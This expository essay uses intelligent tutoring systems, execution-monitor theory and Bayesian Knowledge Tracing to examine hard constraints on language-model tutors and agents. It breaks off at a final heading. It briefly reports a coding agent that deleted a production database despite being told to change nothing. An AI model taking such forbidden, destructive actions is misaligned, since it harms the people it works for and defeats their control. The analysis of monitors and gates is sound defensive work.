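# Keeping hard rules outside the language model: what intelligent tutoring systems teach about constraining learned agents

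## How tutoring systems separate decisions from wording

An intelligent tutoring system (ITS) is software that tracks a student's work step by step and chooses problems, hints and feedback from explicit models of the subject and the student. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* dates the idea to around 1970, when a few researchers set out to reproduce a human tutor with artificial intelligence. Some of the resulting systems reached ordinary classrooms. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (2006) described the Algebra Cognitive Tutor as the most widely used ITS in the world at that time. High-school algebra classes typically used it two days a week and spent the other three on group work and projects.

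Many newer tutoring systems talk to the student through a language model. Often the developers just give the model instructions and let it teach. Others keep some of the ordinary code used in older systems. This code, the controller, decides what help the student may get, and the model, the renderer, only puts that decision into words. They do this to get hard constraints, which are rules enforced by a mechanism the model cannot override, because a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt. Whether these constraints still hold when a capable model writes the words also matters outside schools, because developers now put similar rules around software agents that make payments and change databases.

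A small problem, solving 3x + 5 = 20, is enough to test the idea. Suppose a school wants three rules to hold while a student works on it.

- The attempt rule: no hint before the student has tried the problem.
- The mastery rule: no new topic until the student's estimated mastery of this one passes 0.95.
- The disclosure rule: no reply may reveal the answer (x = 5) or the decisive step (subtracting 5 from both sides) before the controller releases it.

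### Parts and loops

Descriptions of an ITS usually list four parts. The domain model holds the subject matter, including how to solve the problems and often how students get them wrong. The student model holds what the system has recorded and inferred about one student. Tutoring rules select what to do next, and an interface displays it. Designers in the 1980s disagreed about nearly everything these parts should contain, but *Towards knowledge-based tutors* (Sokolnicki, 1991), a survey of their proposals, found that they all wanted a separate module for teaching strategy.

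VanLehn prefers to describe tutors by what they do, and at that level they look similar. An outer loop runs once per task and picks the next one. An inner loop runs once per step within the task and gives feedback and hints. A step is an action in the interface that helps complete the task, so typing 3x = 15 is a step, but clicking "Save" or "Help" is not. The attempt rule depends on this distinction, because otherwise a student could satisfy it by clicking around.

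The mastery rule belongs to the outer loop. VanLehn lists four ways to run that loop: let students choose from a menu, assign a fixed sequence, hold each student in a unit until they have mastered it, or match each new problem to the skills the student still lacks. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor uses the last method, which requires a running estimate of how well the student knows each skill. One common method for this, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, estimates the probability that the student knows a skill and updates it after each right or wrong answer. VanLehn warns from experience that developers build an elaborate outer loop and then discover that teachers cannot use it, because the class has to move through the course together.

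Inner loops differ mainly in when they offer help. Andes, a physics tutor, colours each step green or red and gives a hint only when the student clicks for one. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor does the same but also gives an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits an answer, then gives a little more information with each new submission. Students can override that progression from a menu, so by the definition above it is a default, not a hard constraint. Sherlock, a simulator for troubleshooting aircraft electronics, lets trainees explore freely but blocks any step that would badly damage the equipment or injure the trainee. A programmer can specify each of these help policies without writing any text addressed to a student.

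### Model tracing on one equation

A policy of this kind depends on knowing what the student has just done. The Cognitive Tutors identify this by model tracing, in which the program matches the student's step against its own rules for solving the problem. Two rules are enough to solve 3x + 5 = 20. If a constant is added to the x term, the first rule subtracts it from both sides, giving 3x = 15. If x is multiplied by a number, the second rule divides both sides by that number, giving x = 5.

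A student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who types 3x = 15 has matched the subtraction rule, and the program can credit that skill. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor also allows a student to go straight to x = 5, which matches the subtraction and division rules at once. Typing 3x = 25 matches no correct rule, but it does match a "buggy" rule in which the student moves the 5 across the equals sign without changing its sign. Designers write buggy rules for common mistakes so that the tutor can respond to the particular mistake. Sokolnicki complained that when nothing matched, tutors of this family could only show the correct solution, because they had no deeper account of what the student was thinking.

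A student can write a correct line that the program does not recognise, such as 6x + 10 = 40, which is true but does not bring the student closer to a solution. VanLehn describes three ways to treat an unrecognised step. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor marks it wrong, on the assumption that the program can recognise every correct step. SQL-Tutor marks it right, on the assumption that students will sometimes find new solutions. A tutor could also tell the student that it cannot classify the step. So even for linear equations, someone has to choose which kind of error the program will make.

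The same rules that recognise 3x = 15 also generate it. A model-tracing tutor can therefore always generate the next step, and the tutoring rules determine whether the student sees it.

### Where the early systems drew the line

GUIDON, from the late 1970s, taught students to diagnose infections. It was built on MYCIN, an expert program with about 450 rules for the same job, which solved each case before the lesson began. The student played the consulting physician, asking for facts about the patient and proposing hypotheses, and GUIDON compared these with MYCIN's questions and conclusions. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* contrasts this design with a 1964 tutor that combined medicine and teaching in one branching script. GUIDON kept its tutoring rules, roughly 200 according to Sokolnicki, separate from the medical rules. The tutoring rules selected a discourse procedure, an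 ordered list of kinds of remark to consider making, based on what the student seemed to know, the lesson plan and the topics the student had recently shown interest in.

GUIDON separated teaching from medicine so that another subcould replace medicine. It did not separate decisions from wording, because the tutoring rules also determined exactly what to say. It also did not have anything like a disclosure rule. Clancey assumed that students were well motivated and let them ask GUIDON to finish collecting the evidence and show what they might have concluded.

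Deciding and wording come apart more clearly in Beverly Woolf's work. Woolf and McDonald (1984), in *Context-Dependent Transitions in Tutoring Discourse*, presented Meno-tutor, a program that planned the rhetorical structure of its output and adapted its responses to the individual student's level of understanding. Six years later Woolf (1990), in *Knowledge-based tutors*, a practical guide for builders, put the division in general terms. The tutoring component chooses the goal, the problem, the question or the hint and has no responsibility for language processing; a separate communication model handles syntax and rhetoric. (Meno-tutor treated rhetoric as something to plan and the guide files it under communication, so the boundary was never quite as clean as a diagram makes it look.)

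Woolf's guide also includes a precursor of the disclosure rule. One of its tools ranks the tactics available for a response, and the higher-ranked tactic takes precedence when two conflict. To make the tutor Socratic, the designer ranks "coy" above "be informative", which sets the program to hold back information before any response is worded.

The LISP Tutor, which taught programming in the 1980s, used a simpler method to word its feedback. Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan (2024) report in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* that it had 475 rules covering common programming errors. They write that when a student's error matched a rule, tutors of that generation responded with a predefined template. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor's pop-up messages about particular errors are in the same tradition.

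AutoTutor also constrained its output, although it held a conversation and accepted much freer input. *AutoTutor*, by Graesser, Lu and colleagues, describes a tutor for computer literacy and Newtonian physics that converses in natural language, with a design that drew on research into how tutors and students talk. Students typed whole sentences, and statistical methods estimated which of the expected ideas each sentence contained. Person, Graesser and colleagues explain in *Dialog Move Generation and Conversation Management in AutoTutor* that a component called the Dialog Advancer Network managed the conversation. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as a finite state transducer, a machine with a fixed list of states in which the current state and the student's input together determine the next state and the output. According to VanLehn, AutoTutor opened its turns with one of five grades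 of feedback, from "No" through "Well, almost" and "Okay" to "Yeah" and "Great job!"

### What the old renderer could not do

In tutors like these, the last stage before the screen was a template or a small text generator that could use only what the rest of the program passed to it. For example, the program fills the gap in "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the ___?" with "+ 5" and displays the result. The reply cannot reveal x = 5 because neither the template nor the inserted text contains it. An author might write the answer into a hint by mistake, but anyone could find the error by reading the file, and one correction would fix it for every student.

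This meant the disclosure rule took almost no extra work to enforce, but the systems were stiff and laborious to build. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100 hours of expert time for each hour of student interaction, because experts had to foresee students' misconceptions and script a response to each.

A language model removes most of that labour. It builds a reply one fragment of text at a time, computing which fragments are likely to come next given everything so far and picking one. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and whoever deploys it writes a prompt, the text it starts from. The picking usually involves chance, so the same prompt can give different replies. In *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Mishra (2026) counts this variation among the serious problems with using such a model as a tutor.

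Suppose the prompt contains the equation, the student's last message and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. The language model then determines whether to give a hint, how strong to make it and how to phrase it, all while producing one text. The program never holds a separate value, such as "second-level hint, operation not named", that ordinary code could check against a rule before the text is written. Some models write out their reasoning first, and this may include something that reads like a decision, but it is also text generated by the model, and the reply may not follow it. Keeping the answer out of the prompt does not help much either, because a language model, unlike a template, can work out x = 5 from 3x + 5 = 20.

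A tutor should often withhold the correct and complete answer that most other uses of a chatbot call for, because the point of the exercise is what the student can do afterwards. Students do not always share that goal. VanLehn reports that some guess steps rapidly until the tutor marks one correct, and recalls suspecting, as a volunteer tutor in college, that tutees were playing dumb to get a solution. In a school trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, students who had practised with a chatbot without safeguards did worse on a later exam, taken without it, than students who had never had one.

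### Controller, renderer and check

Mishra and three co-authors respond to the mismatch by dividing up the curriculum. The ITS would handle structured material where precision matters, and the language model would serve as a creative partner for open-ended exploration. That division seems reasonable, but it sets no rules for the model in the part of the course it handles.

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues instead split each turn of the conversation between code and a language model in MWPTutor, a system that teaches mathematical word problems. The system tracks which step of the solution the student is on and how explicit the help has become. In a simplified version, the tutor first asks for the calculation, then states it, then gives its result. Code updates both the step and the level of help, and the language model writes an utterance for each combination. The model also works out the solution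 steps, so it does some of the domain expert's job as well as the renderer's. The aim is to get the student to the correct answer and "if possible, do so without telling them the answer outright".

The model can write these utterances in advance or during the lesson. If it writes them in advance, people can read every sentence before any student does, and the renderer is again a file of fixed text, but the replies take less account of what the student has just said. If it writes them during the lesson, the replies can respond to the student more closely, but nobody knows beforehand exactly what the model will say. In one pair of published transcripts, MWPTutor brought a student to the right answer in 6 turns, while GPT-4, with instructions but no controller, repeated itself for 29 turns and never got there. Human evaluators also gave MWPTutor the better overall score. The architecture does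 not depend on GPT-4, which is a very old model by now, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a current model would behave under the same instructions.

In the running example, a student opens the problem and asks for help. The controller finds no step in the log, so it applies the attempt rule and sends a request to try something first. The student types 3x = 25. Model tracing matches the sign error, and the controller sets a help ceiling, which is the most revealing kind of help it will allow this turn. Here, the help may point to where the mistake happened but may not name the operation that repairs it. The renderer receives the equation, the student's line, the type of error and the ceiling, and writes two friendly sentences. Before they reach the screen, a checker, also ordinary code, searches them for x = 5, for 3x = 15 and for phrases such as "subtract 5". If it finds one, the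 program can ask the model for another version, as MWPTutor does, or send a fallback that a teacher wrote beforehand: "Look again at what happened to the 5."

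## Which rules can be enforced with certainty

A teacher setting up an algebra tutor might ask it not to help too early. No program can follow that request as written, because it leaves out what the help must wait for. The attempt rule makes the tutor wait for the student's first try. A teacher who cares less about timing than about the tutor giving away the solution needs the disclosure rule, and one who worries that the tutor will respond to a student's struggles by moving on to the next topic needs the mastery rule.

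The attempt rule refers to an event in a log, the mastery rule to an estimate, and the disclosure rule to what a piece of text means to its reader. Computer security researchers have worked out which kinds of rule a program can enforce without exception. Their theorems are about sequences of program actions, so applying them to a tutor requires first deciding what counts as an event and what counts as a breach, which is much of the difficulty.

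### The attempt rule as a machine with two states

To enforce the attempt rule, the controller only has to store whether the student has tried the current problem yet. The table shows the state after each kind of event.

| Current state | Student types a step | Student clicks "Help" or "Save" | Tutor sends a hint | New problem opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tried | Tried | Not tried | (no move) | Not tried |
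| Tried | Tried | Tried | Tried | Not tried |

Suppose a student opens 3x + 5 = 20, types 3x = 25 and clicks "Help". The typed line is wrong, but it is an attempt, so the machine is in the state "Tried" and the controller can send a hint. Another student opens the problem and clicks "Help", then "Save", then "Help" again. The machine is still in "Not tried", which has no move for a hint, so the controller blocks it. This decision does not depend on what the hint would have said or how persuasively the student asked for it.

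Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, drew a machine of the same kind for the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. Unlike the event here, reading the file removes a permission instead of granting one. Schneider warned that such a machine captures the intended rule only if its events cover every way of performing the action. A program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure.

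A tutor may likewise have many ways to give a hint, such as a pop-up, a worked example in the help pages or a remark in the chat. If a language model writes the chat and may talk freely before the student's first attempt, even a friendly greeting could contain a hint, and the code would have to interpret the greeting to detect it. A designer can avoid this by treating everything the model writes before the first attempt as a hint and sending only fixed text until then. This makes the greeting duller, but the code can then enforce the attempt rule by checking only events.

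### What a gate can stop

The code that runs this machine is a gate, which checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. Schneider, who calls it an execution monitor, asked which rules a gate can enforce if it can only observe one run of a program and halt it. Such a gate has to evaluate each run separately. It cannot allow a bad action on the assumption that a later one will repair it, because the program might stop first. If a run breaks the rule, the gate must be able to reject it after finitely many steps.

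Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Write P(σ) for "the run σ keeps the rule", σ[..i] for the first i events of σ, and τ for any continuation. A rule is a safety property if, for every run σ where P(σ) is false,

there is some i such that P(σ[..i] followed by τ) is false for every τ.

Every breach of such a rule happens at a definite point in the record, and nothing afterwards can undo it. The attempt rule is of this kind, because a hint sent in the state "Not tried" stays in the log whatever the student does next.

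Schneider proved that a gate of this kind can enforce only safety properties. However, it cannot enforce all of them. A rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a breach happens at a definite moment, but the gate cannot prevent the breach because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by separating the actions a gate can prevent from those it can only observe. In the paper's example, a gate can block logins for three time units after a failure, but it cannot ensure that a delivery follows a request within three time units. By the same reasoning, a tutor's gate can enforce "no second hint within 30 seconds of the first" but not "every request for help gets an answer within 30 seconds".

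The code must also be able to decide, for any finite record, whether that record follows the rule. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a gate able to halt the program before any action can enforce exactly those safety properties that the code can decide in this way and that an empty record satisfies.

The mastery rule meets all of these conditions if read literally. The system stores its estimate of the student's mastery as a number and updates it after each answer, and the gate can refuse to open a new topic while that number is 0.91. The theorem guarantees that the gate can enforce the 0.95 threshold, but not that the estimate is accurate. It therefore can't guarantee a teacher's rule of "no new topic until the student really knows this one", because no log records what the student really knows.

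Schneider showed that several gates running together enforce all their rules at once, so separate pieces of code can handle the attempt rule and the mastery rule. Forbidding additional runs also never breaks a safety property. This is a problem for a school, because a tutor that never says or does anything keeps all three rules.

### Why no gate enforces "the student learns"

The school might add a fourth wish, that the student learns to solve such equations. No finite record can show that this wish has been violated, because a student who has failed for six weeks may still understand tomorrow. The wish is therefore not a safety property, and by Schneider's theorem no gate can enforce it.

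Schneider illustrates this with a shop. A gate can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serving that customer. It cannot make the seller serve, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, class the requirement that every request eventually gets a response as a liveness property, which requires something good to happen rather than forbidding something bad.

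Adding a deadline does not make the wish enforceable. "The student passes Friday's test" has a definite moment of failure, but a gate can only observe the mark. Learning is not an action that the tutor proposes, so the gate cannot approve or block it. Treating learning as an event outside the tutor's control is a modelling choice, not part of the theorems, though it is hard to see an alternative. A school can find out whether students learn by running a trial, as Bastani and colleagues did, but not by checking that the rules held.

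### Replacing a reply instead of ending the lesson

A tutor that ended the lesson whenever the model drafted a bad hint would enforce the disclosure rule but be useless. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied gates that can intervene without stopping the program. Some can suppress a single action, others can insert actions of their own, and an edit automaton can do both. A tutor does both when it discards the model's draft and sends a fallback.

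A gate can be judged by two standards, soundness and transparency. Soundness requires that everything the outside world sees obeys the rule. A tutor that never says anything meets this standard perfectly. Transparency requires that the gate leave the meaning of a run unchanged if the run already obeyed the rule. For a tutor, a leak, where output that breaks the rule reaches the student, is a failure of soundness. Over-blocking, where the gate replaces help the student should have had, is a failure of transparency.

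A gate that can edit a program's actions can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton still enforces only safety properties if it must pass on each acceptable action before it examines the next one and the program may act in any order. If it can hold actions back, it can enforce any decidable rule about single runs, provided the runs eventually end. In their market example, an agent that takes apples must pay for them, so the gate holds back the taking until the payment arrives and then releases both.

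However, a gate cannot postpone every action. Ligatti and colleagues note in the 2005 paper that a gate cannot simulate sending an email, let the program read the reply, and then block the email.

As with the email, the tutor cannot hold back its first hint until it has seen how the third one turns out, because the student needs the first hint in order to respond. Within a single reply, the gate can wait for the whole text before the student sees any of it, unless the tutor displays words as the model generates them.

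Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analysed gates on language-model agents whose actions are irreversible, and proved that letting the gate substitute a different action does not let it enforce any additional rules. Substitution can make the result more useful. A good fallback therefore gives the student a usable reply, but the guarantee is no stronger than if the gate had blocked the original reply.

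### Secrecy and the disclosure rule

The disclosure rule appears to require secrecy, which a gate that watches single runs cannot enforce in general. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. If it prints 1, nothing in that run shows whether the 1 was the secret. A system that always prints the secret bit can produce exactly the same run, but its output reveals the secret. Telling the two systems apart requires comparing what each could have printed in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

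A student guesses x = 4 and the tutor replies, "Are you sure?" If the tutor asks this only after wrong guesses, the reply reveals that 4 is wrong, but if it asks after every guess, the reply reveals nothing. The log of the exchange is the same in both cases, so reading it isn't enough to tell whether the reply revealed anything.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for language-model agents, a gate that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect no violations of this kind of relational disclosure rule.

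That result would defeat the disclosure rule only if the rule were about secrecy in this sense, and the rule fits that definition poorly. A standard test of secrecy compares runs that have the same public information but different secrets. Here the student can see the equation 3x + 5 = 20, which determines the answer. No other run has the same equation and a different answer, so a tutor that printed x = 5 every time would pass the test. The school wants to protect the work of finding the answer, which this definition of secrecy does not cover.

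The rule is better stated in terms of one text and one student. A perfect test would take the conversation so far, the student and a draft reply, and determine whether the draft would reveal the answer or the decisive step to that student. With such a test, the disclosure rule becomes a safety property. The bad event is sending a reply that fails the test before the controller has released the answer, and the gate could be about as simple as the one for the attempt rule.

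Ray proved the general version of this for agents. Given perfect answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties that its memory can represent. Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Ordinary code can check a daily cap on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn access. But a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients requires judging what the email contains, and only a fallible judge can do that.

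The disclosure rule is in the same position as the email ban, or arguably a worse one, because the right verdict depends on what the student knows. "What undoes adding 5?" gives the decisive step to a student who knows that subtraction undoes addition, but very little to one who doesn't. Hints can also reveal the answer in combination. "It is a whole number and it is odd", "it is more than 3" and "it is less than 7" each leave several possibilities open, but together they leave only 5. All three are in the log of a single run, so an ordinary gate could still handle this, but its test would have to read the entire conversation.

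With an imperfect test, the gate must trade leaks against over-blocking. Ray shows that, for any given information about a proposed action, each rate of misses has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges working from the same information can beat it. This result applies to a single decision considered alone. Once blocking changes what the agent tries next, scores collected without the gate may no longer reflect the real trade-off. A tutor constantly faces this problem, since a student who gets a vague fallback will usually ask again.

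Enforcing a stricter rule can restore certainty. Schneider points out that gates advertised as preventing information flow actually enforce a stronger rule that implies it. A tutor could do the same by sending, before release, only sentences that a teacher has approved for the problem. Code can enforce that rule exactly, but it would also block every good reply that nobody thought to approve. Searching the draft for "x = 5" and "subtract 5" is also exact, but a draft can pass the search and still break the disclosure rule, as "Take five away from each side" does by revealing the step.

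### Strict and fuzzy rules

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, sorts the rules that developers impose on language-model applications in a way that fits these cases. One axis runs from strict definitions to fuzzy ones. The other runs from hard enforcement, which is deterministic, to soft enforcement, which relies on a machine-learning model and may fail. For example, a list of forbidden words is a strict rule and code can enforce it, while "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both pairings sound, and recommends using them together in some cases. (A third dimension records where in the application the enforcement happens.)

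Strict rules should not rely on soft enforcement. Baracaldo calls the most common form "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which the developer writes the rule into the prompt and hopes the model follows it. In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database after it was clearly told to change nothing. Access controls outside the model could have prevented the deletion.

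In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested rules with the same form as the attempt rule, such as "identify the customer before opening an order". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for conformance without outside enforcement and 100% when code checked each tool call, the structured request an agent uses to act on other software.

Under this scheme, the attempt rule is strict and should have hard enforcement. A tutor that only instructs its model to wait for an attempt relies on the model's compliance for no good reason. The disclosure rule is fuzzy, so soft enforcement by a verifier (a second model that judges the reply) is reasonable.

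But how a rule is sorted depends on its wording, and a designer can make almost any rule look strict by rewording it. Baracaldo's example of a concrete rule, removing social security numbers and names by pattern matching, works much better for the numbers than for the names, since "Will" and "May" are also ordinary words. If a school redefines the disclosure rule as a list of forbidden strings, the rule moves into the strict and hard corner of the chart, but "take five away from each side" still gets through.

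As worded, the mastery rule belongs in that corner too. The comparison with 0.95 is exact, but the number being compared comes from a statistical model of the student, and neither axis measures how good that number is.

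## Measuring the state the rules depend on

The number that the mastery rule compares with 0.95 usually comes from Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT). *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) calls BKT the most widespread way to model student learning. The threshold is decades old. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a tutor for university programming courses that gave each student extra exercises until its estimate for every rule in a section reached at least 0.95.

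### From answers to an estimate

BKT treats each skill separately and allows only two states: the student has learned the skill or has not. It has no room for half-knowledge, and in the standard version nobody forgets. In the algebra tutor, the subtraction rule and the division rule would each count as one skill. The program sees only right and wrong steps, which are an unreliable guide to the hidden state, because students who know a skill sometimes slip and students who don't sometimes guess. Each skill therefore has four parameters:

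- P(L₀), the probability that a student knows the skill before practising it in the tutor;
- T, the probability that a student who does not know it learns it at any one practice opportunity;
- S, the probability of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill;
- G, the probability of a lucky guess, meaning a right answer from a student who does not.

Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, give the update that runs after every answer. Let p be the current estimate that the student knows the skill. Bayes' theorem first revises p using the answer:

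after a right answer, q = p(1 − S) / [p(1 − S) + (1 − p)G]

after a wrong answer, q = pS / [pS + (1 − p)(1 − G)]

The program then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill by practising it:

new p = q + (1 − q)T

For a right answer, the formula divides the probability that the student knew the skill and answered correctly by the probability of a correct answer from any cause. The learning step is the same after right and wrong answers, since a student can learn from a mistake.

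With P(L₀) = 0.30, T = 0.10, S = 0.10 and G = 0.20, one right answer gives q = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the learning step raises the estimate to 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98, so the gate opens. If a student begins by typing 3x = 25, the estimate for the subtraction skill drops from 0.30 to 0.15. Three right answers after that raise it to 0.49, 0.83 and 0.96.

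The result depends heavily on the guess parameter, G. The table repeats the calculation for an unbroken run of right answers, with G set to 0.40 and everything else unchanged.

| Right answers in a row | Estimate if G = 0.20 | Estimate if G = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 (gate opens) | 0.89 |
| 4 | | 0.951 (gate opens) |

Someone also has to choose which answers count. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching page on these methods, only the first attempt at each item matters, and systems usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. Without conventions like these, a student could raise the estimate by entering steps until one was marked correct.

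### A perfect gate with the wrong guess rate

Suppose the tutor uses G = 0.20 but students who don't know the skill actually guess right 40% of the time, perhaps because all the answers are small whole numbers. A student who doesn't know the skill and doesn't learn it will get the first three questions right with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The developers expected 0.2³, or 0.8%. Each time this happens, the controller computes 0.98 and opens the next topic, and an auditor reading the log would find no breach.

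The 6.4% covers only the first three questions, and the student can keep trying. Shchepakin and colleagues prove that, with sensible parameters, an endless run of wrong answers never drives the estimate to zero. It sinks towards a floor of

(1 − G)T / (1 − S − G)

which is about 0.11 for the numbers above. Three right answers starting from that floor bring the estimate to 0.951. So in this tutor any three right answers in a row will open the gate, however many wrong ones came before. Over ten questions, a student guessing at 40% has a 31% chance of such a run, against 5% for a student guessing at 20%. These are minimum figures, because some sequences with a mistake in the middle open the gate too.

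Raising the threshold would help, but students who already know the skill would have to do more exercises. It's also hard to tell how far to raise it without knowing the true guess rate.

### Fitting the parameters

Developers normally get the four numbers by using software to find the values that best predict earlier students' answers. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed that very different values can appear to fit equally well. One of their parameter sets has P(L₀) = 0.56 and no guessing, while another has P(L₀) = 0.01 and a guess rate of 0.53, which is realistic for a reading tutor whose speech recogniser often accepts misread words. Both have T = 0.10 and S = 0.05. In both, the average student starts with about 53% right answers and improves at the same rate, but by Beck and Chang's count the first set implies mastery after 24 practice opportunities and the second after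 32.

The algebra explains the coincidence. Averaged over students, the probability of a right answer after n practice opportunities is

(1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − P(L₀))(1 − T)ⁿ

Here G and P(L₀) appear only in one product, so a higher guess rate can offset lower initial knowledge. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* derives the same exponential form and notes that it has three parameters, one fewer than the model it came from.

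In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) replied that Beck and Chang had misnamed the problem. A model is unidentifiable if no amount of data could separate two sets of parameters, and Doroudi and Brunskill showed that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions. The average curve discards which student gave which answers, and with that information the two parameter sets above are easy to tell apart. After a student's first right answer, the no-guessing set predicts a 95% chance that the same student's next answer is right, while the other set predicts 58%. The no-guessing prediction is higher because, without guessing, only a student who knows the skill could have got the first answer right.

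The reply seems correct, but it does not make fitted parameters trustworthy. Beck and Chang also fitted BKT to real data from 360 children who had read about 1.95 million words aloud to a tutor. They treated each of the 3,532 distinct words as a skill. An ordinary fit implied that children would need 302 exposures to master "bought", 5,306 for "Rome" and 22,313 for "twist". When they started the fit from rough beliefs about how fast children learn, the figures fell to 24, 16 and 15. Yet the two approaches predicted new children's answers almost equally well. Their AUCs, the probability that a model ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, were 0.614 and 0.620, where 0.5 is chance. A developer who compared only predictive accuracy would have had little reason to prefer the model that opened the gate for "twist" after 15 exposures to the one that opened it after 22,313.

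Doroudi and Brunskill use the term semantic degeneracy for a related fault, in which the best-fitting parameters contradict their intended meanings. They found that it can arise when students learn in a way that BKT does not describe. In one form, G and S add up to more than 1, so each right answer lowers the estimate. A wrong answer can also raise the estimate. With the parameters of the worked example but a starting estimate of 0.05, which is below the floor, one wrong answer raises the estimate to 0.11. Shchepakin and colleagues derive constraints that rule out both cases, along with a fitting method that satisfies them. The constraints guarantee that the estimate moves in the right direction after each answer, but not that it ends at the right value.

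### Comparing the estimate with a test

The obvious check is to test students after the gate opens. Corbett and colleagues did this with 25 students of Lisp, a programming language. The students worked until BKT put every rule in five sections of the course above 0.95, and took three tests along the way. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86%, but the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%. On average, the model overestimated by roughly 8% of the actual score.

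Even so, the gate helped, with 56% of students who worked to mastery scoring at least 90%, compared with 24% of a second group who did only the required problems. An imperfect estimate can still be a much better basis for deciding when a student moves on than a fixed number of exercises.

Researchers ran follow-up studies to find the cause of the overestimate. Loss of motivation was unlikely, because the students who scored below the model's prediction spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting didn't fit either, because the size of the error was unrelated to how long ago the students had covered the material. The researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as using whichever operator was not yet ticked off on the on-screen skill meter. The model overestimated test scores more for students with weaker factual knowledge of the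 language (a correlation of −0.63).

Something similar could easily happen with 3x + 5 = 20. If every problem in the unit adds its constant, a student can learn to subtract the smaller number from the larger one and get each first step right. BKT's mastery estimate reaches 0.98, but the student then sees 3x − 5 = 20 and types 3x = 15. BKT calculated the estimate correctly, but the estimate measured a different skill from the one named in the rule.

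A later Lisp experiment shows even more clearly that the tutor's estimate can differ from what students know. One group used the standard tutor, and another got extra feedback about data structures and what each operator does. Both groups reached the 0.95 criterion after almost the same number of problems, about 40 and 39, so the gate did not distinguish between them. On the test that followed, the standard group averaged 86% and the other group 96%. Half of the standard group scored at least 90%, compared with nine in ten of the other group.

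The definition of a skill is also an assumption, and data can show it to be wrong. In a high-school algebra lesson on vertical motion, Corbett and colleagues had modelled writing the quadratic formula for a projectile as one skill. The error rate among 34 students fell over the first three problems and jumped at the fourth. The first three problems had no constant term and the next three did, so the students were learning two skills. A mastery estimate computed after the third problem would have covered only the easier one. Students at neighbouring computers also help each other, which makes mastery harder to estimate because the log records each answer under whoever typed it.

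### Which students the errors affect

These errors do not affect all students equally. In the early programming tutor, Corbett and Anderson found that students who needed more exercises to reach the criterion did worse on the quiz afterwards, with a correlation of −0.44. If 0.95 had meant the same thing for everyone, the number of exercises needed to reach it should not have mattered much. They suggested several explanations, including transfer to a different programming environment, differences in study habits, and the tutor's use of the same parameters for all students. Using the same parameters would lead the tutor to underestimate the knowledge of students who made few errors and overestimate that of students who made many. Struggling students would then get more practice than the others, but still too little.

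Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough On the Equitability of Knowledge Tracing*, measured this effect in simulation, where every student's true state is known. They created slow learners with T = 0.05 and otherwise identical fast learners with T = 0.30, and fitted one BKT model to a mixture of the two. The fitted learning rate was about 0.10. When this model was used for the gate, it passed 5.5% of slow learners who had not learned the skill and 0.3% of fast learners who had not. With the correct parameters for each group, the figures were 3.0% and 2.0%.

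Simpler rules are not necessarily fairer. A rule that passes anyone who gets three questions right in a row has no parameters to fit, but it passed 10.3% of slow learners too early, compared with 0.9% of fast ones. Requiring five in a row reduced both figures to less than 0.5%, but it increased the number of unnecessary questions per student from four or five to about ten.

The results were worse when BKT's assumptions about learning were wrong. In a second simulation, students improved a little with each question instead of switching from not knowing to knowing. BKT could fit these data only with slip rates of 0.41 to 0.45, so a student could "know" the skill with probability 0.95 and still get almost half the questions wrong. When students reached the fitted model's mastery threshold, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance.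 Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap at 11 percentage points, with chances of 45% and 56%.

Simulated students are simple, and these particular percentages should not be carried over to a school. They do show that a mastery gate can treat every student by the same rule, run without a fault and still send slow learners on with less than fast ones. (Students who never reach the threshold have a different problem, which schools have often solved by letting them through anyway.)

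### More accurate predictions, harder to inspect

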